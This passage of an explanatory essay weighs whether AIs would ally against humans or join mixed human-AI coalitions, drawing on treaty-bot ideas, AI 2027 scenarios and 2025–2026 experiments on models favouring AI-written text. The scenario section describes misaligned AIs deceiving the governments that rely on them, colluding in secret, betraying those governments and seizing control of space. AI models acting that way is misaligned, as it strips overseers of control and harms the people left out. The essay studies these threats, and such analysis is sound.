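Filan also argued that it would be a strange coincidence if humans had already discovered every major improvement in cooperation. Other animals never acquired language, and there may be similar improvements that only AIs can use. Assadi answered that there may be no more improvements of that kind. If there is one, some useful AIs will probably miss it, and they will have reason to worry about how the AIs that adopt it treat humans. Assadi added that people might find ways to improve themselves enough to take part. These answers are reasonable, but neither Filan nor Assadi could say what the next improvement would be, so it is hard to judge how many AIs or humans would miss it.

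### Better coordination could help humans or hurt them

Bostrom and Shulman think strong coordination could help or harm ordinary people. It could give them the stable protection from war and expropriation that a fast-changing digital society would require. But a treaty bot that could enforce minority rights forever could enforce a tyrant's rule just as reliably, and the tyrant would then have less need to keep the public or the elite content.

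The result depends partly on who learns to coordinate first. Companies that become better at it can form cartels, fix prices and obstruct the governments that should regulate them, while governments that become better at it can break up the cartels. Similarly, a group of AIs that coordinated well could exclude everyone else, unless a wider agreement that included humans was strong enough to stop it. If treaty bots can make terms permanent, it matters a great deal whether humans are a party when the first important bots are built.

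Bostrom and Shulman are less sure that AI would help rivals reach an agreement. Better reasoning would remove some disputes over facts. But each side could still threaten to walk away unless it got a bigger share, and a treaty bot can't enforce terms that nobody has accepted.

### A scenario in which three AIs divide space

AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) presents a scenario in which AIs make such a deal. It can illustrate how a deal might work, but it isn't evidence that one will happen.

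Two of its AIs, Agent-4 from the United States and Deep-2 from China, have goals that conflict with their makers' goals. They become partners by combining their operations so closely that neither can seize power alone. A third AI, Elara-3, is loyal to its American makers and the US government. By December 2027, more than a dozen other countries are using Agent-4, and the partners control many weapons. But they put their chance of taking over the world at only 10 per cent and expect Elara-3 to overtake them soon, so they offer it a deal.

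Deep-2 gets 50 per cent of space, Agent-4 gets 25 per cent, and Elara-3 manages the remaining 25 per cent for the United States and its allies. Elara-3 can also do as it likes with Earth, which the other two care little about. Deep-2 gets twice as much as Agent-4 because it has more computing power and the trust of the Chinese government.

In the scenario, the weaker side gets three-quarters of space because Elara-3 wants to avoid the deaths a war would cause and, like the humans it represents, would rather have a smaller share than risk losing everything. By a rough calculation, if Elara-3 had a 90 per cent chance of winning all of space in a war, it would accept 25 per cent only if it thought the war's destruction was as bad as losing another 65 per cent of space. That isn't absurd, because the war might kill billions of people, and a quarter of space might be almost as good for humans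 as all of it.

The AIs enforce the deal with a treaty bot called Consensus-1, which publicly enforces an arms control treaty that stops states from building more powerful AI and secretly enforces the division of space. The bot has to run on most of the world's AI chips, and making new chips that can run only this bot takes almost a year. In the meantime, governments shut down about 90 per cent of the computing power used for AI and cut the fast connections between many of the remaining chips, which badly damages the economy.

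Elara-3 tells the White House everything, but Agent-4 and Deep-2 mention only the arms treaty to the governments that rely on them. Most governments therefore agree to Consensus-1 without knowing its main purpose. In later decades Elara-3 helps overthrow the Chinese government and other authoritarian regimes, which realise too late that their own AIs have betrayed them.

This resembles a partition in that rivals who don't trust each other agree on shares and keep part of the deal secret from those who might spoil it. But the deal doesn't exclude all humans, because the US government has a representative in the negotiations. China's government, most of the world's people and even most Americans have no say. The comparison is also loose because nobody yet owns the space that the AIs divide.

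Kokotajlo, who helped shape the scenario, finds its sequence of upheaval and grand treaty "a bit too fast and a bit too optimistic", although similar things often happen in the group's role-playing exercises. The United States might have kept racing and won, or there might have been a world war. The main author thinks the deal could just as plausibly collapse, and says a deal that holds was easier to model. This author is also more optimistic than the rest of the team about making AIs loyal to humans. Even in the story, the AIs aren't entirely sure that they have built Consensus-1 correctly.

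The idea of Consensus-1 comes from *AI 2027*, which has two endings of its own.

| Version | AIs that make the deal | Does one of them serve humans? | Terms | What happens to humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, race ending | Agent-5 (US) and DeepCent-2 (China) | No | Consensus-1 inherits both AIs' goals | Almost everyone dies in 2030 |
| *AI 2027*, slowdown ending | Safer-4 (US) and DeepCent-2 (China) | Yes, Safer-4 | Safer-4 gets most of space | A US-led world government |
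| 2026 scenario | Elara-3 (US), Deep-2 (China) and Agent-4 | Yes, Elara-3 | 25, 50 and 25 per cent of space | A US-led world government, with three-quarters of space closed to humans |

The 2026 scenario's author tried an ending without Consensus-1 and another in which it protected many nations' interests, but ran into problems with both. The author doesn't know whether those problems reflect something about the world or just a lack of imagination. The table can't settle that, since the same group wrote all three endings. The AIs coordinate well in all three, but humans survive only in the two where one of the AIs works for some of them.

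### The case for mixed coalitions

Kokotajlo's story about Atlantis left open whether AIs would side with each other or with the people they work for. There are several reasons to think many AIs would side with people.

Some AIs may share the goals of particular humans, as Elara-3 does. A commenter under *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* argued that these AIs would naturally form a coalition, because even AIs partly loyal to different companies would all care somewhat about humans. AIs with unrelated goals would share only an enemy. The commenter compared them to the Axis powers, which would probably have turned on each other if they had won the Second World War.

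AIs also already work inside human companies, under human law. Suppose an AI runs a shipping firm that humans own, and keeps part of the profits. If other AIs proposed to take all human property, that would include the firm this AI profits from. Assadi expects that in the future there will be many political communities with different mixtures of humans and AIs. These communities might fight wars and seize each other's property, but AIs wouldn't all be on one side and humans on the other.

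Humans start as the owners of nearly everything, including the computers that AIs run on, so an AI has a practical reason to keep human allies. In the 2026 scenario, Elara-3 overtakes its rivals largely because the United States gives it far more computing power. Its loyalty is also easier to prove, because it is telling the truth and a false story is harder to keep consistent.

The rivals of a coalition of humans and AIs don't need anyone's permission, and they can break laws and cause harm wherever attacking is easier than defending. An AI that consults its human partners may be slower and more restrained, so the coalition needs enough extra resources to make up for this.

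### The gap in ability

These reasons weaken as AIs become more capable. Yudkowsky and Soares think that fast, superhuman AIs would see humans as "little more than statues". Such AIs might feel no more need to include people in their treaties than people feel to include animals in theirs.

Assadi answers with Katja Grace's argument about ants. Ants could do useful work for people, such as cleaning the insides of pipes, but people don't trade with them because ants can't understand an offer. AIs could trade with humans, since humans can understand offers.

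Filan replied that AIs might have forms of business as far beyond humans as a company is beyond an ant. Assadi thought humans would still take part in whatever they could understand, if they and the AIs had started out in the same system of property. Even then, humans might keep every rule they understood and still be left out because they had become irrelevant to the AIs' decisions.

The gap also makes it harder for humans to know who their allies are. In the 2026 scenario, the US government has Agent-4 and Elara-3 test each other's loyalty, but the results are too ambiguous for human scientists to interpret with confidence. The governments that choose Agent-4 are also in a mixed coalition. They think Agent-4 will protect them from American power, but it is using them.

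Bostrom and Shulman suggest one way round this. Most people will never be able to check an AI, but they may trust an authority that can. If groups that distrust each other each trust a different authority, and the AIs those authorities approve all give the same answer, the groups could all accept it. They could check a treaty bot the same way. This would work only if at least some of the authorities could tell an honest AI from a dishonest one, and if the AIs they approved did not share a hidden flaw.

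A mixed coalition would also protect only the humans in it. A government with a loyal and very capable AI could treat other countries much as the great powers treated Poland.

### What current AI systems do

Researchers have begun to test whether today's AI models prefer other AIs to humans. In an experiment that Laurito and colleagues published in 2025, language models chose between two descriptions of the same item, one written by a person and one by a model. The items were 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films. The same five models wrote the AI descriptions and made the choices, and they saw each pair in both orders.

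*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reports that AI models chose GPT-4's product descriptions over human-written ones between 77 and 95 per cent of the time, depending on which model was choosing. Human judges chose GPT-4's 36 per cent of the time.

Żatuchin then used 21,828 of these choices to test whether each model especially preferred its own writing. Models chose their own text about 2 percentage points more often than the other results would predict. That difference could well be chance, and the data make a preference of more than about 4 points unlikely. So the five models shared a preference for AI writing in general, even though they came from competing companies.

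This pattern may not show AIs siding with each other, because the models were judging text and nobody told them who had written it. Other research that Żatuchin cites found that models give higher scores to wording that is predictable to them, whoever wrote it. In the runs that recorded the order of the options, position alone typically decided about 40 per cent of the choices. A person selling something to these models could ask a model to write the description, whereas Poles and Zulus had no comparable way to join the great powers. The models in the experiment are also old by the standards of late 2026.

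In *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, Bo (2026) told eight models whether they were judging a human expert or an algorithm. The models rated the humans as more trustworthy on various tasks. But when they were then shown how well a human and an algorithm had performed, and had to bet on one of them, they chose the algorithm disproportionately often, even when it had done worse. Their preference changed with the way Bo asked the question, so it is hard to say that the models favour either side.

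*Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that models asked for advice repeatedly rank AI first among the options. But a model that recommends a career in AI is favoring a subject, which is different from being loyal to other AIs.

None of these experiments involved AIs making a deal or gave a model something to gain by helping another AI against a person. Markets are a closer comparison, because rival sellers can all gain at the buyers' expense. Economists have found that simple pricing programs can learn to keep prices high in simulated markets without being told to. But the division there is between sellers and buyers, and the programs would overcharge an AI customer as readily as a human one.
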